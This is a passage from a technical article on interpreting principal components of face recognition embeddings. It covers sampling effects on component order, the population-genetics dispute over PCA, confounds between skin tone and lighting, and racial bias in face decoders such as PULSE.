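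The statistic was well below 1 for every attribute, so no attribute divided the photographs into separate clusters as identity does. The attributes ranked similarly in FaceNet and ArcFace, although the values were generally higher for FaceNet. These statistics are more useful than the p-values, which were calculated as if the distances were independent. They are not independent, because 500 photographs produce 124,750 distances and each photograph contributes to 499 of them. Shuffling the labels between people would give a more reliable test.

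The researchers then asked whether attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs have a greater effect on the distances. For each attribute, they calculated the entropy of its label within one person's photographs, which is zero if the label never changes and highest if half the photographs have the attribute. Male and Bald had low entropy, while Smiling had high entropy. In all five recognition models, attributes with lower entropy tended to have a greater effect, with rank correlations between entropy and effect from −0.57 to −0.66.

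This fits the purpose of recognition training, but the entropy measure also makes rare labels look stable. Most people in CelebA have no images labelled Bald, so their entropy for that label is zero whether or not baldness is a stable attribute. The result suggests that a leading component of a recognition model is more likely to vary with Male than with Smiling, though distances alone can't identify that component.

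A component is a single straight direction. It can carry hair colour for every face only if changing the hair colour moves different embeddings in roughly the same direction. The same researchers tested part of this requirement with a generator that could alter one attribute of an artificial face at a time. They created over 120,000 images, recorded the direction in which each small change moved the embedding, and compared it with the directions for nearby embeddings of the same artificial person. Their measure is the average of

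1 − cos(angle between the two directions)

which is 0 if all the directions agree and 1 if they are perpendicular on average.

The directions agreed most for changes in age and head angle, and least for low-level changes such as contrast and illumination. To check the measure, the researchers trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on artificial faces in which only one attribute varied for each person. This should teach a model to ignore that attribute, and the disagreement did increase most for the attribute that varied. The low disagreement for age makes it more plausible that a component could follow age, as Kansy and colleagues' pictures suggested. But each comparison used only one artificial person, and ageing could move another person's embedding in a different direction.

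### Removing the attribute

Another way to test for an attribute is to remove it from the embeddings and see what changes. Let Δ be the average embedding of the "yes" photographs minus the average of the "no" photographs, and let u be Δ scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from a centred embedding x gives

x′ = x − (x·u)u

The two groups now have the same average, so the label is uncorrelated with position along any direction. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, apply principal component analysis after this step. Their "fair" components capture as much variance as possible while remaining uncorrelated with the chosen attribute. They developed the method to keep models that use the data from discriminating, but the same calculation can show how much a component depends on an attribute. If a component's variance falls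 sharply when we remove the Male direction, much of its variation lay along that direction.

After the removal, the formula implies that a linear probe should do no better than chance on the photographs used to calculate Δ, so this result provides no evidence about the network. A more informative test is whether a non-linear classifier can still predict the attribute. Kleindessner and colleagues show that it cannot if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, but it may succeed for other distributions. Suppose the "no" photographs all lie at the centre of a circle and the "yes" photographs lie evenly around its edge. Both groups have the same average and no straight line separates them, but the distance from the centre shows which group each photograph belongs to.

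Removing the sex direction from a dataset can leave information related to sex that non-linear classifiers can still use. Kleindessner and colleagues found this with Adult Income, a dataset of personal records. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 and measured the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions. With ten components, removing the sex direction reduced the difference from 18 to 4 percentage points for a linear classifier, but only from 20 to 16 points for a small neural network. For a classifier with curved boundaries, the difference stayed at 16 points.

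Kleindessner and colleagues also tried the method on CelebA, using the raw pixels of 80 by 80 greyscale photographs instead of embeddings so that they could display the results directly. After they removed the direction for eyeglasses, every face seemed to have something like glasses, so it was hard to tell who had really worn them. The same happened with moustaches and beards. Smiles also became hard to detect, but the faces changed more. The method appeared to fail for baldness and hats, because they could still tell that the faces they examined were not bald or had no hat. They judged all these results by eye and did not train a classifier to detect the attributes in the altered pictures.

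They suspected that the failures were due to the great variety of hats and of faces that are not bald. For example, a black cap darkens the top of a picture, and a white cap lightens it. If both are equally common, the two changes can cancel out in the average, leaving little for the method to remove, even though each cap is visible in its own photograph. Glasses change roughly the same pixels in a similar way, so their average contains more of what distinguishes them.

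Wearing_Hat might correlate only weakly with every component of an embedding because different hats move the embedding in different directions. Yet Terhörst and colleagues' non-linear classifier could predict very accurately from FaceNet embeddings whether a person was wearing a hat. A weak correlation with each component is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't encode an attribute.

Removing one attribute can also affect others. Male and Wearing_Lipstick are closely linked, so removing Δ for Male probably also makes lipstick harder to detect. A component that then loses most of its variance could have carried either attribute. Repeating the test on men and women separately helps show which. If the component still separates women with lipstick from women without it, gender alone cannot explain the match.

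## Does the order of the components show how much an attribute matters?

No, the components are ordered only by how much this set of embeddings varies along each one, which doesn't show whether the model needs a given component to tell people apart. The order also depends on which photographs the researcher analyses.

### Rare attributes

Suppose a share p of the photographs has some attribute, and the average embedding of these photographs lies a distance g from the average of the rest. The overall mean falls between the two group averages, closer to the larger group. It is (1 − p)g away from the group with the attribute and pg away from the group without it. Averaging the squared distances over all the photographs gives the variance that the attribute adds:

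p × (1 − p)²g² + (1 − p) × p²g² = p(1 − p)g²

McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, found the same arrangement for genetic data from two populations, with the larger sample closer to the centre.

With some invented gaps, the formula gives:

| Attribute | Share of photographs | Gap g | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 50% | 3 | 2.25 |
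| Dark skin | 10% | 4 | 1.44 |
| Dark skin in a balanced sample | 50% | 4 | 4.00 |

If the two attributes are uncorrelated and lie along perpendicular directions, attractiveness comes before skin in the first sample, even though dark skin moves the embedding further. With the same model, skin comes first in the balanced sample. The order switches when people with dark skin appear in about 17% of the photographs, so the two estimates of their share in CelebA, 16% and 26%, give different orders.

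When a group is under-represented in a dataset, its difference from other groups can therefore be missing from the leading components. If someone checks the first three components of CelebA for skin tone and finds nothing, the reason may be that CelebA has too few dark-skinned people.

A small group can even disappear from the components. McVean simulated two populations that had recently split from the same ancestors, with 80 genomes from one and 20 from the other. The first component did not separate the populations with 10 or 100 genetic markers, but it did with 1,000 or more.

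Random matrix theory predicts such a threshold. If an embedding of D numbers varies equally in every direction, with variance 1, apart from the attribute, then the first component of N independent faces can pick up the attribute only if p(1 − p)g² is greater than about √(D/N). For 512 numbers, the threshold is 0.72 with 1,000 people and 0.23 with 10,000. An attribute with a share of 10% and a gap of 2 adds a variance of 0.36, so the first component would not pick it up in the smaller set. In the larger set it would, but it would still point about 43° away from the attribute's true direction. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and those directions can also keep a rare attribute out of the first component.

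### Correlated attributes

The calculation for Male and Wearing_Lipstick applies to any two attributes that a model encodes along perpendicular directions, each scaled to variance 1. If their correlation is r, the components are the sum and the difference of the two attributes, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. This holds for any nonzero r, so a correlation of just 0.05 still gives two half-and-half mixtures, with variances of 1.05 and 0.95.

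The mixture is less even if the attributes have different variances. In the balanced sample above, where skin adds 4.00 and attractiveness 2.25, a correlation of −0.2 would turn the first component about 17° away from the skin direction, so it would still be mostly skin, with some attractiveness.

Uncorrelated attributes can also mix, because a model need not encode them along perpendicular directions. If the directions of two uncorrelated attributes meet at an angle φ, the components are again their sum and difference, with variances 1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ. Choosing photographs in which the attributes are unrelated doesn't prevent this, since the angle comes from the model.

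### Unstable directions

If r is exactly zero, both variances equal 1, and so does the variance along every other direction in the plane of the two attributes. The analysis then has no reason to prefer one direction to another, and the result depends on small accidents of sampling. Nearly equal variances cause similar trouble. For data that follow bell curves, the typical error in the angle of a component, within the plane it shares with its neighbour, is about

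√(λ₁λ₂) / ((λ₁ − λ₂)√N) radians

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the two components and N is the number of independent faces. With 1,000 faces, components that hold 5% and 3% of the total variance have an error of about 3.5°. If they hold 5.0% and 4.8%, the formula gives 44°, which is too large to be accurate but means that the two directions are close to arbitrary. One researcher might find an age component followed by a glasses component, while another with different photographs from the same source finds two mixtures of age and glasses.

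The plane that contains both components is much more stable, as long as the next component has clearly less variance, so it makes sense to draw faces from all over the plane instead of naming its two axes. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so men can appear at opposite ends in two analyses of almost the same photographs. Researchers can prevent this by agreeing, for example, that a particular reference photograph always gets a positive score.

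Comparing models is also difficult because, as Pandolfo and colleagues note, even a different random seed in training can produce embeddings with similar content but incompatible geometry. Face recognition models may be more alike than this suggests. In *Revealing and analyzing the shared structure of deep face embeddings*, McNeely-White found that one model's embeddings could be compared directly with another's after only a rotation or other linear transformation, with little loss of accuracy.

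Rotating the embeddings rotates the components with them, so every photograph keeps its scores and the components keep their order. Other linear transformations can stretch some directions more than others, which can change the order. McNeely-White compared demographic groups by the whole subspace each group's embeddings occupy, so the comparison doesn't rely on any single direction.

### Variance and usefulness

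Even a stable component with a lot of variance may be of little use for the researcher's task. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* with TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs of everyday things. They computed the principal components of the pixels and made two filtered versions of the collection. One kept only the leading components, which held 90% of the variance, and the other kept only the last components, which held 20%, so the two sets overlap slightly. They then trained a new network on each version to name the object in the picture. Accuracy was 45% with the leading components and 55% with the last ones.

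The exception was images without a background, where the leading components were already useful for classification. This matters for faces because a tightly cropped portrait has less background than a street scene. Balestriero and LeCun also worked with pixels rather than embeddings. Recognition training suppresses variation in backgrounds and lighting, so the same experiment on face embeddings might show a smaller gap or none. Still, the result agrees with the early eigenface research, in which later components were better than the leading ones for telling known faces from unknown ones.

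They found a related problem with autoencoders. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embedding ranged from 50% to almost 90% on ten ImageNet categories. An embedding that produces good pictures may therefore lack information that matters for another task.

In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called eigenvector masking. A masked autoencoder usually learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. With eigenvector masking, it instead learns by predicting a random selection of hidden principal components from the rest. With the best setting for each method, a linear probe on the embeddings reached 59.0% accuracy with eigenvector masking and 50.7% with patch masking on CIFAR-10, a set of small object pictures. On TinyImagenet, the figures were 22.5% and 15.5%.

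The hidden components were chosen at random, so the improvement doesn't show that the low-variance ones are the most useful. The method depends on a network being able to partly predict one component from the others, which is possible because component scores are uncorrelated but usually not independent. Deleting a component from an embedding may therefore leave much of that component's information in the others.

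Both studies measured how useful components are to a new classifier. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that comes closer to showing what a model itself uses. The researchers trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of ones and zeros. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one required a complicated combination of inputs. The network answered both perfectly on new examples.

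In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first few components separated the examples by the easy feature and showed almost no trace of the hard one, although the network's output depended equally on both. Similar differences appeared in other kinds of networks, including the convolutional networks that many face models use.

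Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that features a network learns early tend to take up more variance, and simple features are usually learned first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before the easy one, the difference in variance shrank. The second is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. This could affect attractiveness if it depends on combinations of features. In CelebA, for instance, smiling made the Attractive label more likely for women and less likely for men.

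A feature that is common in the training data also tends to get more variance, so rarity can reduce an attribute's variance in two ways. If few training photographs show dark skin, the model may learn a smaller gap g, and if few of the analysed photographs show it, p(1 − p) is also smaller. Balancing the analysed photographs corrects p(1 − p) but not g.

Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features with strong signals and overlook others that matter just as much. They don't conclude that researchers should give up such analyses. The easy feature was easy to find, and the network did use it.

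### The dispute in population genetics

Geneticists have argued for years about the order of components, because they use plots of the first two to infer where populations came from. They turn each person's genome into a list of numbers, one for each position where people commonly differ, and plot each person's scores on those two components.

McVean showed that such a plot can change depending on which people are sampled. He modelled nine populations arranged in a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours. The first two components reproduced the grid when every population was sampled equally, but unequal samples distorted it. He wrote that sub-sampling to make the groups more equal was "the only way to avoid this problem". He also showed that different histories, such as isolation and migration, can produce the same plot.

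Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, wrote that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need to be re-evaluated. His main illustration treats colours as populations, each described by three numbers. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green (0, 1, 0), Blue (0, 0, 1) and Black (0, 0, 0). When the samples are equal in size, Black appears in the middle of the plot, 0.82 from each of the other colours instead of the true distance of 1. By changing the sample sizes, Elhaik made Black appear closest to Blue, Red or Green, so three imaginary research groups could each appear to prove a different origin for Black.

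One of Elhaik's plots has 10 samples each of Red and Green, 5 of Blue and 200 of Black. By the formula for rare attributes, Blue adds a variance of only about 0.022, compared with 0.042 for Red or Green, so it falls almost entirely on the third component, which the plot leaves out. Calculating the components by hand puts Blue and Black about 0.07 apart in the plot, although they are exactly 1 apart when all three components are included.

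*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub by dshriner, reworks the colour example along these lines, separating the calculation of the components from the decision to drop some of them. This addresses the criticism that the components themselves are wrong, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the first two components and assumes the distances in the plot are accurate.

Elhaik found the same effect with human genomes. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, Europeans appeared between Africans and East Asians. *Typological thinking in human genomics research contributes to the production and prominence of scientific racism* (2024) gives a less artificial example. Two widely used genetic collections form neat continental clusters, partly because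 of how their makers chose people, whereas samples from New York City form a continuum. Likewise, a face collection of mostly very light and very dark skin could make skin tone look like two separate types.

Elhaik also rejected McVean's remedy of equal samples, arguing that they give accurate plots only when the populations are arranged symmetrically, which real populations are not. Equal samples can't make two components show every distance correctly, but they do make p(1 − p) the same for every group. The order of the components then depends much more on the gaps, which are probably what most readers think they are seeing.

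Elhaik's strongest conclusion is that the method is useless even for exploration, because it lets researchers pick the result they prefer. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the study, shared part of this concern, telling Technology Networks that researchers who run the analysis several times will be tempted to choose the output that makes the best story. This temptation is a good reason to publish every run. The rearranged plots are not arbitrary, though, since one can calculate them from the sample sizes. Elhaik also allows that the method may work better on other kinds of data.

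The dispute has since spread to the study of fossils and skulls. *Retraction* (Behrens, 2025) withdrew a paper by Nima Mohseni and Elhaik that had extended the criticism to physical anthropology. Elhaik could no longer verify its findings, while Mohseni disagreed with the retraction. The retraction doesn't affect the colour example, which anyone can recompute. In July 2026, Bryn Mawr College announced a paper by a different team, Raskin and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that principal component analysis "Fails to Recover Phylogenetic Structure in Hominins". Phylogenetic structure here means the family tree of humans and their extinct relatives.

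### Checking whether a component is stable

The best argument for principal component analysis is that it gives a first look at data without needing labels. CelebA's 40 attributes don't cover everything a model may have learned, so a component can reveal an unlabelled pattern, such as the link between smiling and ethnicity in the FERET portraits. Novembre and Stephens, two geneticists quoted by Elhaik, defended the method on similar grounds in 2008. They agreed that the results depend on the details of the dataset, but considered the method extremely useful for investigating and summarising population structure.

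Resampling can show which components are worth interpreting. *Analysis and Application of European Genetic Substructure Using 300 K SNP Information* (2008) included a split-half test, which checks whether two halves of the data give consistent results, among its criteria for judging components in 952 people of European descent. For faces, a researcher can draw people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's photographs together, and recompute the components, perhaps 1,000 times. The agreement between an original component v and its counterpart v′ is

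|v·v′|

which is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. A component that usually scores 0.98 is stable enough to name, while one that usually scores 0.5 is not. When several components have similar variances, it is better to compare the subspaces they span.

A stable component can still be misleading. *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* (2024) reports that components in genetic data sometimes reflect close relatives in the sample or faults in the measuring chips instead of ancestry. Duplicate photographs or a common cropping error could produce a similarly misleading component in a face dataset, and it would reappear in every resample.

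Resampling also keeps the original dataset's proportions, on average. If 10% of the people have dark skin, about 10% of each resample will too, and skin will stay low in the order. Testing the effect of the proportions requires changing them. *The peruvian genome project* (2025) did this by weighting each sample in inverse proportion to the size of its group, and also resampled within groups. *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics* (2023), a bird study, compared the full dataset with a more even subsample. The comparison suggested that uneven sampling had exaggerated the differences between well-sampled, inbred populations.

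Weighting faces by skin tone would raise the variance due to skin tone in the earlier example from 1.44 to 4.00. But the weighting requires a skin-tone label for every person, so the method loses its main advantage. The result is also noisier. If 100 of 1,000 people have dark skin, those 100 get half the total weight, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted people.

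The number of components a researcher examines also matters. *Inference of gene-environment interaction from heterogeneous case-parent trios* (2023) tested three methods for choosing this number on simulated families from four populations, which require three components. All three methods worked well when the populations were equal in size. When the sizes were unequal, one method kept a single component in all 5,000 simulations, while another correctly kept three every time.

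van Waaij, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of population structure inferred by principal component analysis or the admixture model*, offer a way to find people whom the chosen components represent badly. They use the leading components to predict each person's genetic data, subtract the prediction, and look for correlations between different people in what remains. If the components fit well, little correlation should be left after a correction for the calculation itself.

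The exact correction relies on the statistics of genetic data, but the idea also applies to faces. Suppose we keep only the attractiveness component in the first sample above. Leaving out the skin-tone difference then shifts every dark-skinned face by 3.6 units and every other face by 0.4, so the squared error is 81 times as large for a dark-skinned face. The errors for dark-skinned faces all point in the same direction, so these faces would show up as a group with correlated remainders even if nobody had labelled their skin tone.

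## Is a change that looks like skin tone or attractiveness really that?

A stable component can still be mislabeled. If faces look paler along it, the cause may be skin tone, but it may also be brighter lighting, a viewer who notices complexion first, or a decoder that has mostly learned to draw pale faces.

### Skin and light

Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, treated the face as a matte surface, which reflects light equally in all directions. The brightness of a point p in the picture is then

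E(p) = a(p) n(p)·s

where a(p) is the share of light that the surface reflects, n(p) is the direction it faces, and s is an arrow towards the lamp, longer for a stronger lamp. Skin that reflects half as much light under a lamp twice as strong has exactly the same brightness at every point. In this model, nobody can tell the two apart from the skin pixels alone. The background or the whites of the eyes may help, if the same lamp lights them.

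The arrow s has three coordinates, so without shadows every picture of one motionless face is a mixture of three images. Other researchers had suggested that the first three eigenfaces mainly capture lighting and that dropping them would improve recognition. Belhumeur and colleagues tested this on 330 photographs of five people, each lit from many directions, and on 160 photographs of 16 people in which lighting, expression and glasses varied.

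| Test | Error with the leading components | Error without the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, known under frontal light, tested with light from 45° | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Five people, known under frontal and extreme light, tested with light from 45° | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Sixteen people, tightly cropped faces | 24.4% | 15.3% |

Dropping the three components helped in every row, though the first improvement was only nine of 65 photographs. With light from 30°, dropping them made no difference in the first test. Belhumeur and colleagues also doubted that the leading components carry only lighting. They had given all the pictures the same average brightness and contrast, so the three components mostly reflected the direction of the light, which tends to make one side of the face darker than the other. A component that darkens the whole face evenly is more ambiguous, because both exposure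 and skin tone can have that effect.

Several photographs of the same person can help test whether a component reflects skin tone, since skin pigment changes little from day to day. Let ρ again be the share of a component's variance that lies between people. A property that is the same in all of a person's photographs can account for at most ρ of the variance, so its correlation with the component's score cannot exceed √ρ. If ρ is 0.4, the correlation with a person's actual skin tone is at most 0.63, and at least 60% of the variance has other causes. CelebA has enough photographs of each person to estimate ρ for every component.

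A high ρ doesn't prove that the component follows pigment, because gender and face shape also stay the same across a person's photographs, and some people's photographs may all come from one brightly lit event. Laboratory photographs allow a more direct test. If moving or dimming the lamp shifts one person's score by 1.5 standard deviations, and light-skinned and dark-skinned people in the collection differ by 1.2, lighting alone could produce the whole difference.

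Recognition training reduces the effect of light but doesn't remove it. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied police portraits of Caucasian and African American women, using a model trained with a variant of ArcFace. On average, the model gave two photographs of the same woman a lower similarity score if she was Caucasian. The researchers measured how much skin brightness differed between the two photographs in each pair, then matched Caucasian and African American pairs with the same difference. Among the 1,000 matched pairs with the smallest differences, the gap between the groups' similarity scores was 46.8% smaller than in the full collection.

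That reduction reflects both the matching and the choice of unusually consistent photographs, which raised both groups' scores. It still shows that exposure affects the embeddings, even in portraits taken under nominally controlled light. Exposure faults were also unevenly distributed. Among the Caucasian women's photographs whose skin pixels clustered around a single brightness, 40% were nearly white over at least a quarter of the skin. A component that followed washed-out detail would separate the two groups in this collection, and a viewer could easily mistake it for skin tone.

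### Measuring skin instead of photographs of skin

A researcher who correlates a component with skin lightness usually has to measure the lightness from the same photographs. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared such measurements with readings from a colormeter, a device held against the cheek that lights the skin with its own lamps. They had colormeter readings for 345 volunteers, photographs from nine cameras, and photographs from earlier visits. Lightness estimated from different photographs of the same person varied considerably relative to the colormeter readings. Only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation.

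Noisy lightness measurements can also make a skin-tone component look like a race component. Suppose a component's scores correlate with true lightness at 0.8 and depend on race only through lightness, which correlates with race at 0.75. The scores then correlate with race at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If only 40% of the variance in measured lightness comes from true lightness, the scores correlate with the measurement at 0.8 × √0.4 ≈ 0.51, so race seems to fit better even though the component follows lightness. Howard and colleagues simulated a recognition system whose performance depended only on lightness and found that, with noisy lightness estimates, their statistical model could wrongly select race as the explanation.

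When volunteers answered the standard medical questions used to assign Fitzpatrick skin type, their types correlated more with self-reported race than with colormeter readings of their skin. A good match between a component and Fitzpatrick type is therefore weak evidence that the component follows skin colour.

Lighting errors may also be larger for dark skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) measured the error in typology angle, the skin measure that combines lightness with yellowness, for virtual humans made from photographs. For the two lightest classes of skin, the error was similar under all three lighting set-ups. For the darkest class, the median error rose from 11 under one set-up to 54 under another. Cameras may behave differently from these computer renderings, but the result is a reason to check measurement error separately for each skin tone.

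### What can pass for attractiveness

No instrument measures attractiveness, and the workers who labelled CelebA could have responded to make-up, age, a smile or picture quality as well as to face shape. In Park and He's model, youth, make-up and smiling all raised the chance of the Attractive label, so a component that follows any of them will probably correlate with the label too.

The partial correlation shows how much of the match remains after allowing for one rival explanation. Let r be the correlation of the score with Attractive, q its correlation with make-up, and c the correlation between Attractive and make-up. The partial correlation is

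(r − qc) / √((1 − q²)(1 − c²))

With invented values of r = 0.30, q = 0.60 and c = 0.45, it is only 0.04. Almost all of the apparent match with attractiveness could then come from make-up. The same calculation works for age or smiling, and a regression can include all of them at once.

Make-up may be part of what the workers found attractive. Adjusting for it shows whether the component is related to the attractiveness label beyond what make-up explains. It doesn't show that the workers were wrong to call the faces attractive, or that make-up didn't influence them.

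CelebA also allows a comparison of component scores within the same person, between photographs that have the Attractive label and photographs that don't. Bone structure is unlikely to explain a difference between the two sets, but make-up, expression, lighting or a few years of ageing could. If the scores differ about as much within people as between them, "attractive face" is a poor name for the component, and "flattering photograph" may be more accurate. A small within-person difference is harder to interpret, because even duplicates of one photograph sometimes have different Attractive labels.

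Image quality is the easiest alternative explanation to test because a researcher can change it directly. Soft focus or heavy compression removes wrinkles and blemishes, which may make a person look younger. A researcher can blur copies of the same photographs and recompute their component scores to measure the effect of sharpness alone. If a slight blur shifts the scores towards the "attractive" end by as much as the difference between labelled groups, the component may have little to do with the label.

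### Who names the component?

Even with perfect photographs, different people may see different things in the same row of faces. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) studied this in *A View From Somewhere*, using 638,180 judgements of 4,921 portraits. For each judgement, one of 1,645 annotators saw three faces and picked the one that looked least like the other two, without having to choose a word such as "Black" or "old".

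The researchers trained a network to turn each face into a list of numbers that would predict these choices. In the version that allows for differences between annotators, each annotator a also has a weight between 0 and 1 for every dimension d, and the similarity of faces i and j for that person is

simₐ(i, j) = Σ (weight of d for a)² × wᵢ(d) × wⱼ(d)

where wᵢ(d) is the value of face i on dimension d. The probability of picking the third face as the odd one out is proportional to e raised to this similarity.

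Suppose faces 1 and 2 both have a value of 2 on a dark-skin dimension, faces 1 and 3 both have a value of 2 on an old-age dimension, and all other values are zero. An annotator who gives skin a weight of 0.9 and age a weight of 0.5 picks face 3 as the odd one out 87% of the time. An annotator with the two weights swapped picks face 3 only 9% of the time, because they mostly group the same faces by age instead of skin tone.

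The version without annotator weights used 22 dimensions. Other annotators viewed faces sorted along each dimension and described what they saw, including gender, ethnicity, age, face width, baldness and facial hair. The network learned these dimensions from human choices and they may overlap, so they are not principal components. Eight of the 22 had a correlation above 0.9 with another dimension. The dimensions describe what people use to compare faces, and a viewer is likely to use the same features to interpret a component picture.

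When Andrews and colleagues gave each judgement the weights of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the one who made it, the share of correct predictions fell from 61.7% to 52.8% (guessing would give 33%). A classifier could also use the weights to tell apart annotators of different nationalities or ancestries. Given one annotator from each of the two largest groups, it would rank them correctly about 86–88% of the time. This doesn't prove that nationality itself changed what people noticed, because the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how they understood the task. But a component that seems obviously about skin tone to one research team may look different to people elsewhere.

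The annotators were told to ignore expression, but dimensions for smiling and neutral faces still appeared, so the instructions didn't fully control what they noticed. Telling viewers to ignore lighting when they judge skin tone may work no better.

Andrews and colleagues' way of naming dimensions would also work for component pictures. They collected between 23 and 58 short descriptions of each dimension and counted the topics, so a reader can see how many people agreed. The people who describe a component should come from several countries and shouldn't know which attribute the researchers hope to find. If 30 of 50 viewers write "pale skin" and 15 write "bright light", the researchers should measure both skin tone and lighting.

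Andrews and colleagues also tested whether the order of the faces made visual sense. They asked people to place 20 new faces along each of the 22 sorted rows, without explaining what the rows meant. The similarities between faces calculated from these placements had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the network. This correlation covers all the dimensions together, so one or two could still make little sense. It also can't show that a dimension's name is right, because people can place a face correctly in a row sorted by brightness while believing that the row is sorted by complexion.

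### What a decoder invents or erases

The decoder in a traversal has to fill in whatever the embedding leaves out. The best-known example of how this can go wrong is *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method for enlarging photographs. It starts with a tiny picture, sometimes only 16 by 16 pixels, and searches the output of StyleGAN, a face generator trained on the FFHQ portraits, for a sharp portrait that would shrink to the same picture.

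Many different faces shrink to the same 256 pixels, so the search finds a face that fits, which may not be the original. According to the blog AI Weirdness, a Twitter user gave the program a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama soon after its release, and it produced a white man. Others then found that it often made people white.

Menon and colleagues looked for the cause. Searching a wider or narrower part of the generator's range made no apparent difference, and neither did starting from many random points. Failed searches didn't explain the pattern either, because the program found a matching portrait for 79.2% of Black faces and 83.4% of white faces, but for at least 87% of every other group. They concluded that the generator itself produced white faces much more often. An earlier analysis they cite had classified 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces as white and 10.1% as Black.

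The usual test data made the problem harder to notice. Menon and colleagues had evaluated the program on CelebA-HQ, which they describe as almost 90% white, and saw no sign of it. A decoder for face embeddings can also look accurate on CelebA even if it reconstructs darker-skinned faces poorly.

A calculation shows how the training photographs can change the skin in a decoded face even if the embedding stays the same. Suppose dark faces have a lightness of 40, light faces have a lightness of 65, and the embedding of one dark-skinned person favours dark skin by odds of 9 to 1. A decoder trained to minimise squared error draws the average of the faces that fit, weighted by how common they were in training:

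| Dark faces in the decoder's training photographs | Chance that this face is dark | Lightness drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 42.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 52.5 |

With the second decoder, a light-skinned person whose embedding favours light skin by the same odds would come out at 64.7, which is almost exactly right. Nearly all the error therefore falls on the dark-skinned person. A generator that picks one realistic face instead of averaging would draw the dark-skinned person with light skin about half the time.

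Some inputs may produce no face. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports that the PULSE program had no output after 200 steps for 7,908 (26%) of 30,000 CelebA-HQ pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Leaving such failures out of a set of component pictures could change its mix of faces, so it helps to publish the failure rate for each group.

### Does a balanced training set solve the problem?

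*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied nine neural networks that compress images. Each has an encoder that reduces a face to a short string of bits and a decoder that redraws the face from those bits. At 0.02 bits per pixel, a 64 by 64 pixel face must fit into about 82 bits. The researchers trained the networks on CelebA and on two racially balanced collections, then tested them on a fourth collection with labels for skin, eyes, hair, nose and lips.

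Standard measures of image error were almost the same for every racial group. But when the researchers trained classifiers to predict the labels from the redrawn faces, they found large differences between groups. As the number of bits fell, African faces lost their skin and hair type more than others did, and Asian faces lost their eye type. All nine networks followed this pattern to some degree. A decoder's average pixel error is therefore a poor guide to whether it preserves skin tone.

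The type of network mattered too. Diffusion models changed the skin type of African faces the most, while the one model with adversarial training changed it the least. For eye type, the order was reversed. Kansy and colleagues also used a diffusion model as their decoder, but it received a face embedding instead of a compressed image, so it might not share the weakness.

Of the two balanced collections, training on FaceARG reduced the differences at moderate compression, but training on FairFace did not and sometimes made them larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a collection balanced by race can still have an uneven mix of skin types within each race. Some lightening remained even after training only on African faces. In their test collection, 58% of the African faces had Fitzpatrick type V skin and 39% had type VI, and a network trained on a similar mix might draw the darkest faces too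 light. Training only on type VI faces preserved dark skin much better.

Part of the measured loss came from the classifier. When Qiu and colleagues blurred the original photographs, the classifier moved more than 30% of the African faces to a skin type that was rare in their group, compared with at most 6% in the other groups. The compression also changed the faces themselves, because human annotators' success at recognising the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32% at the strongest compression, though the classifier's dropped further. Anyone who uses a classifier to measure skin in a traversal should first test it on blurred photographs of known people.

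A face embedding of 512 numbers can hold far more than 82 bits, so these results don't give the size of the error in a typical component picture. They show that the type of decoder and its training photographs can both change apparent skin tone, and that balancing the photographs by race may not be enough to prevent this.

### Checking the decoder

One check is to decode the same steps with a second generator, as Todorov and colleagues did for one of their models. The two generators should differ in design and training photographs. If both were trained on FFHQ, they could agree because FFHQ has too few dark-skinned faces. Agreement between a diffusion model trained on FFHQ and an autoencoder trained on many more dark-skinned faces would be better evidence.

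Another check is to put the decoded faces back through the recognition model. If D is the decoder and F is the model, the share of the intended step that survives is

v·[F(D(t + αv)) − F(D(t))] / α

A value near 1 means the two pictures differ along the component by about as much as the researcher intended. A value near 0 means the decoder erased the change. The embedding may have moved in other directions, so the researcher should also report the length of that movement.

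A face can pass this check and still be wrong. Shrinking the picture of the white man in the Obama example gives something close to the original pixelated picture, so it passes PULSE's own test. Similarly, a decoder could add paler skin that hardly affects the embedding, while a change in the nose produces almost the whole step. To test this, one can restore the original skin colour in the decoded picture and compute its embedding again. If almost the whole step remains, the paler skin wasn't needed to produce it.

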